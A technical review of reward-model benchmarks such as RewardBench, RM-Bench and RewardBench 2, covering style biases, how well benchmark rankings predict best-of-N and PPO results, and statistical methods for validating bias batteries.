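Reward models can score well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs partly by recognizing the format of the answer. The chosen solution always gives its final answer in a box, while the rejected solution always gives it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73% in one case.

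Most of the changes apply equally to both responses, so they measure stability, as *Reward Auditor* does, rather than preference for a feature. Swapping the answer formats is closer to a conflict pair, because it gives the worse response a feature that had always accompanied the better one. The overall average mixes these two kinds of test. It also mixes realistic noise with changes few users would make, such as encoding the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places.

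Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the changes lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.6 for a model with standard training. Slightly more than half of the difference between these drops came from the new model's lower accuracy on the original pairs (66.4%, compared with 70.6% for the standard model). The rest came from its higher accuracy on the changed pairs (57.7%, compared with 54.1%).

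### Which biases recur?

Three of the batteries test similar biases on scalar reward models. "Lost" means the share of correct choices that became wrong.

| Bias | Bharadwaj and colleagues | *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | Fein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Models choose longer answers more often than people do | 13–38% lost when the worse response is longer | One model favors verbose solutions; the other four penalize them |
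| Formatting | Models choose lists about as often as people do | 20–50% lost when the worse response looks better | Not tested |
| Confidence | Not tested | 6–28% lost when the worse response sounds certain | All five prefer a plain wrong answer to a hedged one |
| Sycophancy | An agreeable tone: models choose it slightly less often than people do | 11–21% lost when the worse response agrees with or flatters the user | Accepting a wrong suggestion: 24–63% |
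| Level of detail | Models choose vague answers more often than people do | 8–38% lost when the worse response has more specific details | Not tested |
| Order | Not tested | Tested only on generative judges, as the order of responses | All five react to the order of options in the prompt |

Biases toward length, confidence and some form of sycophancy recur across the batteries, but other findings in the table appear to conflict. Reward models seem to favor both vague answers, which cover many topics briefly, and specific ones, whose impressive details don't make them correct. A model that rewards the appearance of thoroughness could prefer both. Formatting counts as a bias in one battery and as a preference shared with people in another, because only the first puts the formatting on a worse response.

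Three reward models appear in both JudgeBiasBench and the battery by Fein and colleagues, so their results can be compared directly:

| Test | Skywork-V2-Llama | Skywork-V2-Qwen | AllenAI-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBiasBench: correct choices lost when the worse response is longer | 15.5% | 12.5% | 38.2% |
| Fein and colleagues: accuracy lost when the correct solution is verbose | 7.5 points | 13.9 points | 25.0 points |
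| JudgeBiasBench: correct choices lost when the worse response sounds certain | 6.3% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Fein and colleagues: accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 22.6 points |
| JudgeBiasBench: correct choices lost when the worse response is sycophantic | 13.7% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| Fein and colleagues: yields to a wrong user | 30.8% | 23.7% | 58.3% |

AllenAI-Instruct looks the most biased toward length in JudgeBiasBench and the most biased against it in the other battery. The prompts may explain the different results, since extra explanation can seem more valuable in a general conversation than in a school mathematics problem. The model may also be reacting to other changes introduced by the rewriting.

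The confidence tests rank the three models in opposite orders. In the test by Fein and colleagues, the hedge takes up most of a one-sentence answer, whereas JudgeBiasBench uses an assertive tone throughout a full-length response. Only the sycophancy tests rank the models in the same order. Two random orderings of three models would match one time in six, so the match is weak evidence that the two sycophancy tests measure the same thing.

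## What does RM-Bench measure, and is its ranking worth predicting?

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick out a correct response when a wrong one is longer or has more formatting. Its ranking is a useful guide to which reward models work well in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, the ranking can help rule out very bad reward models, but there is little evidence that it puts the decent ones in the right order.

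### Small errors in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is meant to fix a weakness of earlier benchmarks, which often paired a better response from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model. A reward model could do well on such pairs just by recognizing the strong model's style.

In RM-Bench, the wrong response may differ from the correct one by a single word. In one example, the correct response says the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition (being in two states at once), and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" (a link between particles). A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer wrong response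 has a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

The benchmark covers four domains, each with its own way of making the responses:

| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 factual questions from AlpacaEval | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer after GPT-4o inserts a factual error |
| Mathematics | 529 problems from MATH | A GPT-4o solution with the right answer | A GPT-4o solution with a wrong answer |
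| Code | 228 tasks from HumanEvalPack | A GPT-4o program that passes the tests | A GPT-4o program that fails them |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game | GPT-4o's answer | A refusal by GPT-4o under instructions to be overcautious |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284, such as how to make a bomb | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B |

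Human annotators checked the chat responses and dropped any prompt where the correct answer contained a mistake or the wrong answer lacked the intended error. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept only the problems with both a right and a wrong attempt. The harmful requests are an exception to the general design because their wrong responses come from a different language model, so a reward model could still use style as a shortcut there.

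GPT-4o's original responses are usually long and use Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown from each response to make a detailed plain version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three versions of the correct response and three of the wrong one.

The difference in length between styles varies a lot by domain. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style, while correct code responses average 503 and 664. Wrong chat responses are also about 16% longer than correct ones in both detailed styles, so even a comparison within one style doesn't fully control for length. Liu and colleagues describe checks on the original responses but no separate check after the rewriting. This may be another weakness, because a summary could leave out the error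 that made a response wrong.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

RM-Bench compares every correct response to a prompt with every wrong one, which gives a grid of nine comparisons. The percentages here are an invented reward model's accuracy in chat:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal: 70% | Hard: 40% | Hard: 25% |
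| **Correct: detailed** | Easy: 90% | Normal: 72% | Hard: 55% |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy: 95% | Easy: 85% | Normal: 74% |

In the Normal cells, both responses have the same style. In the Easy cells, the correct response has the richer style, and in the Hard cells the wrong one does. Each score is the average of three cells:

- Easy accuracy = (90 + 95 + 85) / 3 = 90%
- Normal accuracy = (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72%
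- Hard accuracy = (40 + 25 + 55) / 3 = 40%

The chat score is the average of these three, or 67.3%. If the model also scored 60% in mathematics, 55% in code and 90% in safety, its overall score would be (67.3 + 60 + 55 + 90) / 4 = 68.1%. The four domains have equal weight, although mathematics has nearly three times as many prompts as chat.

### Style bias and knowledge in the same score

The Hard pairs are conflict pairs for length and formatting, but a reward model that ignores style won't necessarily do well on them. A model that ignored both style and content would get about 50% on all three scores. A model that always chose the richer style would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, which also averages to 50%.

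Some of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested come close to these extremes:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |
| SteerLM-70B | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 52.5 | −6.0 |
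| Tulu-v2.5-13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 | 71.5 |

The last two models have almost the same average, so their places in the overall ranking don't show how differently they treat style. SteerLM-70B has little preference for either style and little ability to recognize the correct response, while the Tulu model nearly always chooses the richer style.

SOLAR has one of the highest Hard scores, but it does worse when the correct response is the richer one. It seems to favor plainer responses, which is also a bias. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy measures style bias better than Hard accuracy alone, though opposite biases in different domains can cancel out. For example, a Tulu model trained on a dataset called Nectar prefers rich responses in chat, where it scored 74.5% on Easy and 15.9% on Hard, but plain ones in mathematics, where it scored 32.1%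 on Easy and 63.6% on Hard. Across all four domains, the difference is only 16.1 points.

A style bias also hurts a model much less in the overall ranking than in Hard accuracy. Skywork's Hard accuracy is 28 points below its Normal accuracy, but its average is less than 5 points below Normal because the same bias helps it on the Easy pairs. A bias battery should therefore predict Hard accuracy better than it predicts the overall ranking. A battery that includes length and formatting tests would also partly repeat the measurement it is meant to predict.

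The overall score depends mostly on how well a model recognizes correct content, and this ability varies by domain. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, so verbosity should not affect its correctness scores. Liu and colleagues found that these correctness scores separated right responses from wrong ones only in safety; in mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

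A reward model's form also affects its ranking. Liu and colleagues compared scalar reward models with DPO models trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models' implicit rewards were 2 to 5 points more accurate on average, as long as the calculation included the reference model. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that implicit rewards handle paraphrases worse, because RM-Bench doesn't test paraphrases.

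RM-Bench covers only two stylistic features. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu reward model strongly preferred programs without any explanation, a bias that the benchmark doesn't measure. They also acknowledge that a reward model built on GPT-4o might favor GPT-4o's style, but say they tested no such model. That reasoning doesn't apply to later comparisons, several of which include GPT-4o itself as a judge.

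### From 46.6% in 2024 to above 80%

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average on RM-Bench in 2024, but its Hard accuracy was 46.6%, which is worse than random guessing. That is the figure most often associated with the benchmark, though other models had higher Hard accuracy, including Nemotron at 56.1% and SOLAR at 69.4%.

Even the Skywork model's 46.6% Hard accuracy overstates how well it did on most kinds of question. It scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. Without safety, the average would be 31%. The code score was low although the styles differ least in length there. The model barely distinguished good programs from bad ones (54.5% accuracy across all styles), so a mild preference for a style could decide the comparison.

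Overall scores rose quickly in 2025. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reached 82.4% by training on more than 40,000 comparisons, with specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used 26 million preference pairs. These are overall scores from those two studies and from two published in 2026:

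| Reward model | Year | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 74.4% |
| HelpSteer3 model built on Llama-3.3-70B | 2025 | 82.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 82.6% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 2025 | 82.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2025 | 83.9% |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 75.7% |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 76.1% |

The best score from 2025 is probably higher than any of these. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the strongest model in its series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, beat all existing open reward models on RM-Bench, and that the series also outperformed recent generative reward models. The best score is therefore probably less than 16 points below the maximum.

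The two models from 2026 are generative judges with new training methods. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two responses and to label features such as length as immaterial before it decides. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a judge for getting the verdict on each criterion right, as well as the final choice. *RIGHTDIFF* describes its results as state of the art, but its comparison table omits the Skywork-V2 models, one of which scored 6.5 points higher from the same base model, Qwen3-8B. The second paper's comparison also omits them.

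Averages above 80% don't show that style bias has gone away, and they aren't comparable with the 46.6%. Easy and Normal scores can't exceed 100% each, so a model that averages 82.4% must have a Hard accuracy of at least 3 × 82.4 − 200 = 47.2%. Its Hard accuracy is probably much higher, but the average alone doesn't guarantee that.

The room for improvement differs by domain. RightDiff-Qwen3-8B scored 92.4% in safety, 75.9% in mathematics, 73.1% in chat and 63.2% in code. Models with similar averages can also have different strengths. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% overall and the smaller RightDiff-Qwen3-4B scored 74.1%, but JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B was 13 points better in mathematics and 17 points worse in chat.

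The ranking still separates strong reward models from weaker ones, but it doesn't reliably order the strong ones. For a model with about 80% accuracy in every domain, the 95% margin of error on the average is at most about 2.3 points, which it reaches if the nine comparisons for each prompt always come out the same way. For the difference between two such models, the margin could be as large as 3.3 points, though subtracting their results prompt by prompt would usually reduce it. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model is clearly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. But six of the 2025 models average between 81.1% and 82.7%, and their order could easily change with a new set of prompts.

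Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. InternLM2-20B-reward scored 68.3% in the original study and 72.1% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored 69.0% and 71.3%. The original paper gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another, and its published accuracies fit 183. If later researchers used a smaller set, that may explain some of the difference. Anyone who wants to predict the ranking should run all the reward models on the same copy of the benchmark.

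### What went wrong with RewardBench

RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 were both designed to address problems with RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and it quickly became the standard test.

Two of its flaws come from how the pairs were made. Correct and incorrect mathematics solutions differ in answer format, as described earlier. GPT-4 also decided which response was better for some of the difficult chat prompts, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that this favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

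RewardBench also became too easy. The best models now exceed 95%, and higher scores no longer reliably indicate a better reward model. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0% on RewardBench and the much smaller Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B scored 85.2%, but the smaller model has the higher average on the six other benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 68.6% to 67.0%. The same study found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data, so their ranking largely compared similar models.

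Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and more independent of other tests. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the researchers checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations of language models. Most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

The six subsets test different skills:

- **Factuality:** the wrong responses contain factual errors, some of them natural and some requested.
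- **Precise instruction following:** only one response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Math:** the questions come from users and range from school to college level.
- **Safety:** the reward model has to recognize when a response should refuse or only partly comply.
- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly different question.
- **Ties:** a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, without strong preferences among the correct ones.

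Some of these choices resemble the controls in a bias battery. In the instruction subset, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so their general quality is similar. For the other subsets, Malik and colleagues used responses from many models, because they found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. But RewardBench 2 doesn't vary length and formatting systematically, so it can't be used to measure how much of a reward model's error comes from style.

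Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model chose correctly in 90% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would choose correctly against three wrong responses 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The best model in the study, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall and 66.3% on precise instructions.

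### Does a higher rank lead to a better policy?

Developers care about benchmark rank mainly because they expect a better reward model to lead to better responses. Liu and colleagues tested this with four Tulu reward models and the four policies trained with them using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset.

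In the first comparison, policies trained with reward models that had higher Hard accuracy in chat lost less of their score when the Arena-Hard-Auto evaluation corrected for style (length and formatting). But one reward model had a Hard accuracy of 52.8% and the other three had between 12.6% and 20.2%, so the result depends heavily on that one model.

They then compared RM-Bench scores with the policies' performance in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely points follow a straight line), with a p-value of 0.07, compared with a correlation of 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-values imply that each correlation uses 12 points, one for each combination of four reward models and three domains. Even if those points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench.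 They call the relationship strong in the abstract, but these data can't even show that RM-Bench is a better predictor than RewardBench.

The analysis has two other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code usually has a consistent style. That is reasonable, but choosing the score by domain makes it easier to find a correlation. The downstream tests also partly overlap with the benchmark, because XSTest supplied safety prompts for RM-Bench and was one of the safety tests for the policies.

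The same overlap affects the paper's best-of-N experiment. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores chose better responses to problems from MATH and HumanEval, but RM-Bench takes its math problems from MATH and its coding tasks from an extended version of HumanEval. The paper plots the relationship without giving a coefficient.

Other researchers doubt that RewardBench predicts policy quality at all. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) created Preference Proxy Evaluations, which tests reward models on human votes from Chatbot Arena and on correct and incorrect answers from five standard benchmarks. Their study is one of several that *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites as evidence that RewardBench scores correlate weakly, or even inversely, with results in best-of-N sampling or policy training.

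Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of the link between benchmark scores and downstream performance. For best-of-N, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, and each of 113 reward models chose the response it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This correlation may not hold when stronger language models write the responses. The researchers tried stronger models, but so many of the responses were correct that a reward model's choices revealed little about its quality.

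They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model. They published each reward model's RM-Bench score as well, which makes it possible to calculate how well RM-Bench predicts both outcomes. These are Spearman correlations calculated from their results:

| Reward models included | Number | RM-Bench and best-of-N | RM-Bench and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
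| Without the three weak models | 14 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Only strong models that match the policy | 9 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

The three weak models scored between 33% and 56% on RM-Bench, and Malik and colleagues included models deliberately trained on reversed labels. The nine matching models come from the same Tulu line as the policy and were trained on prompts similar to those used for PPO.

RM-Bench scores predict best-of-N results well in the first two rows. The correlation of 0.44 among the nine matching models isn't statistically significant, but those models are also very similar, with RM-Bench scores between 65.9% and 69.1%.

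With PPO, RM-Bench is mainly useful for identifying reward models that work poorly. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine evaluations. Training with the three weak reward models brought it to 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4, while training with each of the nine matching models brought it to between 59.5 and 60.7. The differences among those nine models are so small that their order may be mostly chance. Malik and colleagues also reported only the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which may have narrowed the gaps further.

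The negative correlation in the second row comes largely from the reward models with the highest RM-Bench scores. The top three of the 17, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored between 70.1% and 71.2%. They were also the three best at choosing among the Tulu model's responses in best-of-N sampling. But PPO with these reward models produced policies that scored only 54.5 to 56.4, little better than the starting point.

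Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy share a base model but were trained differently after that. Two Tulu reward models whose training prompts differed from the PPO prompts also did worse than the matching ones, though by less (57.0 and 58.5). The gap remained when the researchers reduced the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325. They recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-ranking reward model to their own language model rather than use the published reward model directly.

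The evidence that lineage matters is still limited, because all the policies started from one Tulu model. The Llama-based reward models may be worse for reinforcement learning in general. To rule that out, researchers would need to train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model and see whether the result reversed.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the difference between two scores, but reinforcement learning uses it. According to Malik and colleagues' summary, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that performance in RLHF also depends on the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to a prompt.

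A simple case shows why variance matters. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and r(y) the reward model's score for it. Training tries to raise the average reward, J = Σ π(y)r(y). If the policy has one adjustable number θ(y) for each response, and a softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities, then the effect on J of a small increase in θ(y) is

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y)(r(y) − J).

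When all the likely responses have nearly the same score, r(y) − J is close to zero for each of them, and training barely changes the policy.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time. Reward model A always scores the good answer higher, but only by 0.04. The good answer is then 0.02 above the average, so the push toward it is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Reward model B separates the answers by 1 point but gets the order wrong on 20% of prompts. Its push is 0.25 in the right direction on 80% of prompts and 0.25 in the wrong direction on the rest, for an average of 0.15. Model B is less accurate, but it initially moves the policy toward good answers 15 times as fast. Model A would be the better choice for best-of-N sampling, where the size of the difference doesn't matter.

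If model A's differences were equally small everywhere, a developer could multiply all its scores by 25. Some training methods rescale rewards automatically. For example, group relative policy optimization, which Chen, Huang and colleagues used to train their judge, divides the reward differences for each prompt by their standard deviation. But rescaling also magnifies random errors in the scores, which may be as large as the real differences when the scores vary little.

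The variance in scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might clearly separate the GPT-4o responses in RM-Bench but give almost identical scores to everything another policy writes. This could explain part of the lineage effect, since the Llama-based reward models might have ranked the Tulu model's responses correctly but with differences too small to train on. Malik and colleagues didn't test this. Before training, a developer could sample several of the policy's responses to each prompt and measure how much the reward model's scores vary.

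## How would one test whether a bias score predicts a ranking?

A bias battery has predictive validity for RM-Bench if reward models' bias scores predict their RM-Bench ranking. *PRMB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for reward models in counseling dialogues, describes this kind of predictive ability as a core requirement for any reward-model benchmark. Calculating a correlation from two published tables of scores takes minutes, but the correlation can be high even if bias does not lower the models' RM-Bench scores, so the study has to rule out other explanations.

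### Making the forecast first

A researcher who sees the RM-Bench results too early can adjust the forecast to fit them. A sound study would therefore go in this order:

1. Fix the hypotheses, the controlled pairs and the weights that combine the bias scores into one number. Also fix the result to forecast. Hard accuracy is the natural choice, because the overall RM-Bench average depends mostly on recognizing correct content.
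2. Choose a panel of reward models by a stated rule, such as every open scalar reward model released in the past 18 months. The panel should vary in size, base model and training data. Picking only very biased and very unbiased models would inflate the correlation.
3. Run the battery on every model in the panel.
4. Publish the predicted order, along with the result that would count as a failure.
5. Run every model on the same copy of RM-Bench and compare the two orders.

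Many reward models already have public RM-Bench scores, which makes step 4 hard to do honestly. A forecaster who knows the models' reputations may be able to predict their ranking without the battery. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked GPT-5.5 to predict language models' benchmark scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them.

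The forecast should therefore come from a fixed formula, and nobody who knows the models should adjust it. Testing reward models released after the battery was published would be better still, since nobody could have known their scores.

### Comparing the two orders

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. Here are five invented reward models, and the forecast ranks the least biased first. The difference between a model's two ranks is d.

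| Reward model | Bias score | Forecast rank | Hard accuracy | Actual rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 71% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 78% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 58% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 14 | 4 | 64% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 49% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

If some models tie, each gets the average of the places they share, and the researcher calculates Pearson's coefficient on the ranks instead.

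With only five models, a correlation of 0.8 can arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 agree with the forecast at least this well, so a random order would do so about 7% of the time.

The coefficient also does not depend on the size of the gaps between models. Models A and B are 7 points apart in Hard accuracy, but ρ would be the same if they were 0.1 points apart. It is therefore useful to report how often the forecast puts two models in the right order when their accuracies clearly differ.

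### How many reward models are enough?

Fisher's approximation gives a rough 95% interval for a correlation r. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.6, the intervals are:

| Reward models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
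| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With 10 models, the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The range is still wide with 40 models. The approximation was designed for Pearson's coefficient, so intervals for Spearman's should be slightly wider.

Published panels can be smaller than this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and the quality of policies trained with them. All of its published Spearman coefficients could come from a panel of six models. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.37 correlation would run from about −0.63 to 0.91.

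Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between a benchmark of professional tasks and one that tests search agents, but only five language models had scores on both. They warn against inferring a meaningful relationship between the benchmarks, because all five were frontier models and the strongest overall tended to do best on everything.

Sampling error in the bias scores tends to pull their correlation with the ranking toward zero, so a battery with few response pairs per hypothesis may seem unable to predict the ranking only because its scores are imprecise.

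### Forty models from eight families

Fisher's formula assumes that each model is an independent case. Reward models often aren't independent, because developers release several sizes of one model or train different base models on the same data. If 40 reward models came from eight families of five, and models in the same family behaved almost identically, the panel would provide little more information than eight independent models. The interval for a correlation of 0.6 would then run from about −0.18 to 0.92.

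Families can also create a correlation. Suppose one developer's 10 models all have low bias scores and high RM-Bench ranks, while another's 10 have high bias scores and low ranks. The correlation across all 20 would average about 0.75 even if bias scores were unrelated to rank within each family. Some other difference between the developers, such as the quality of their mathematics data, could explain the difference in rank.

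To allow for this, a researcher can resample whole families rather than individual models when estimating the interval. A more demanding test is to fit the forecasting formula to all but one family, predict the results of the family left out, and repeat this for each family. A formula that only reflects the fact that one developer's models are good should predict poorly in this test.

Reward models can be grouped into families by base model or by training data. Skywork-V2-Llama, for example, shares a base model family with some of its competitors and training data with Skywork-V2-Qwen. The researcher should therefore run the test twice, first leaving out families defined by base model, then families defined by training data.

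### When general ability explains both scores

A strong reward model is likely to do well on both a bias battery and RM-Bench simply because it identifies correct answers, especially if the battery uses conflict pairs. One can account for this by testing incremental validity, which is how much the bias score improves a forecast based on simpler measures such as model size and ordinary accuracy.

Partial correlation does this for one simpler measure at a time. Let x be the rank for low bias, y the rank on RM-Bench and a the rank for ordinary accuracy. Then

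r(xy, holding a fixed) = (r_xy − r_xa r_ya) / √((1 − r_xa²)(1 − r_ya²)).

Suppose low bias correlates at 0.6 with RM-Bench rank, and ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.7 with low bias and 0.8 with RM-Bench rank. The partial correlation between low bias and rank, controlling for accuracy, is 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09, so the bias score adds almost nothing to what accuracy already predicts. If accuracy correlated at only 0.3 with low bias, the partial correlation would be 0.63, and the bias score would improve the prediction considerably.

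If style bias lowers a model's accuracy on a general benchmark, controlling for that accuracy removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Accuracy on the plain versions of the battery's own pairs is a better control, because neither response in those pairs has the misleading feature.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran this kind of test on language models, not reward models. They asked whether four commonsense reasoning benchmarks predict performance on eight other tasks that depend on everyday knowledge, such as working out what someone falsely believes. They tested 23 models from six families and used three control benchmarks, which covered grammar, mathematics and graduate-level science.

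Some simple correlations were high. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word such as a pronoun refers to, correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task. But most of the eight tasks had no such relationship with the commonsense benchmarks, and some of the control benchmarks also predicted scores on individual tasks. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and the control scores together, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They acknowledge that 23 models give little statistical power for so many controls.

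They then left out one family at a time and measured how much adding the commonsense scores improved a baseline formula that used model size and the control scores. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as giving every model the average score, and negative for anything worse.

| Task | R² with size and controls | R² after adding commonsense scores |
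|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Physical plausibility of stories | 0.04 | 0.45 |

These gains suggest that commonsense scores have some predictive value across families. But part of the gain on false beliefs comes from a baseline that was worse than guessing the average. The second column also reports the best of several formulas for each task, which inflates the result. On sarcasm and another test of social inference, R² stayed below zero with every formula that used commonsense scores.

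The rankings would also have been a poor guide for choosing a model. A model's accuracy rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 places if the 23 models were shuffled at random.

### A baseline that knows nothing about bias

A bias score has to beat a good baseline, because benchmark scores are easy to predict from each other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

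BenchPress first stretches percentage scores near 0 and 100, where models bunch together, and puts every benchmark on a common scale with an average of zero. Its prediction for a model on a benchmark is then

a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where a is the model's average on the benchmarks with known scores, u₁ and u₂ are two numbers that describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two numbers that describe the benchmark. BenchPress chooses these numbers to fit the known scores, then converts the prediction back to the original scale.

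Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding known scores and predicting them. The median error was 4.6 points. A simpler method, which adjusts each benchmark's average for the model's overall strength, was off by about 8 points. On a typical benchmark, BenchPress ordered 84% of pairs of models correctly, and 92% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. An August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks had a similar median error of 4.4 points.

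Two numbers per model are enough because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them. This pattern dominates the data, and a smaller one separates subjects such as coding and competition mathematics. Reward-model benchmarks may overlap less than this. Still, a bias battery that predicted RM-Bench to within five points would prove little if a reward model's scores on other benchmarks predicted it just as closely.

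A useful test compares two forecasts for model families left out of the fitting, one based on size and ordinary accuracy and one that also uses the bias score. If adding the bias score reduced the typical error from 6 points to 4.5, the battery would have incremental validity. If the error stayed at 6, the battery might still measure bias well, but it wouldn't help predict the ranking.

### When the battery and the benchmark resemble each other

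RM-Bench tests length and formatting with response pairs that GPT-4o rewrote. If a bias battery does the same, a high correlation between its scores and RM-Bench rankings could mean only that both measure how reward models react to GPT-4o's rewriting.

Social scientists have a standard way to check for this problem. A measurement has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measurements of different things. The comparisons should include measurements made with different methods, so that a shared method can't account for the agreement.

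*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to 56 language model benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. The researchers labeled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then calculated Spearman's coefficient for every pair of the remaining 48. They resampled whole model families to estimate uncertainty.

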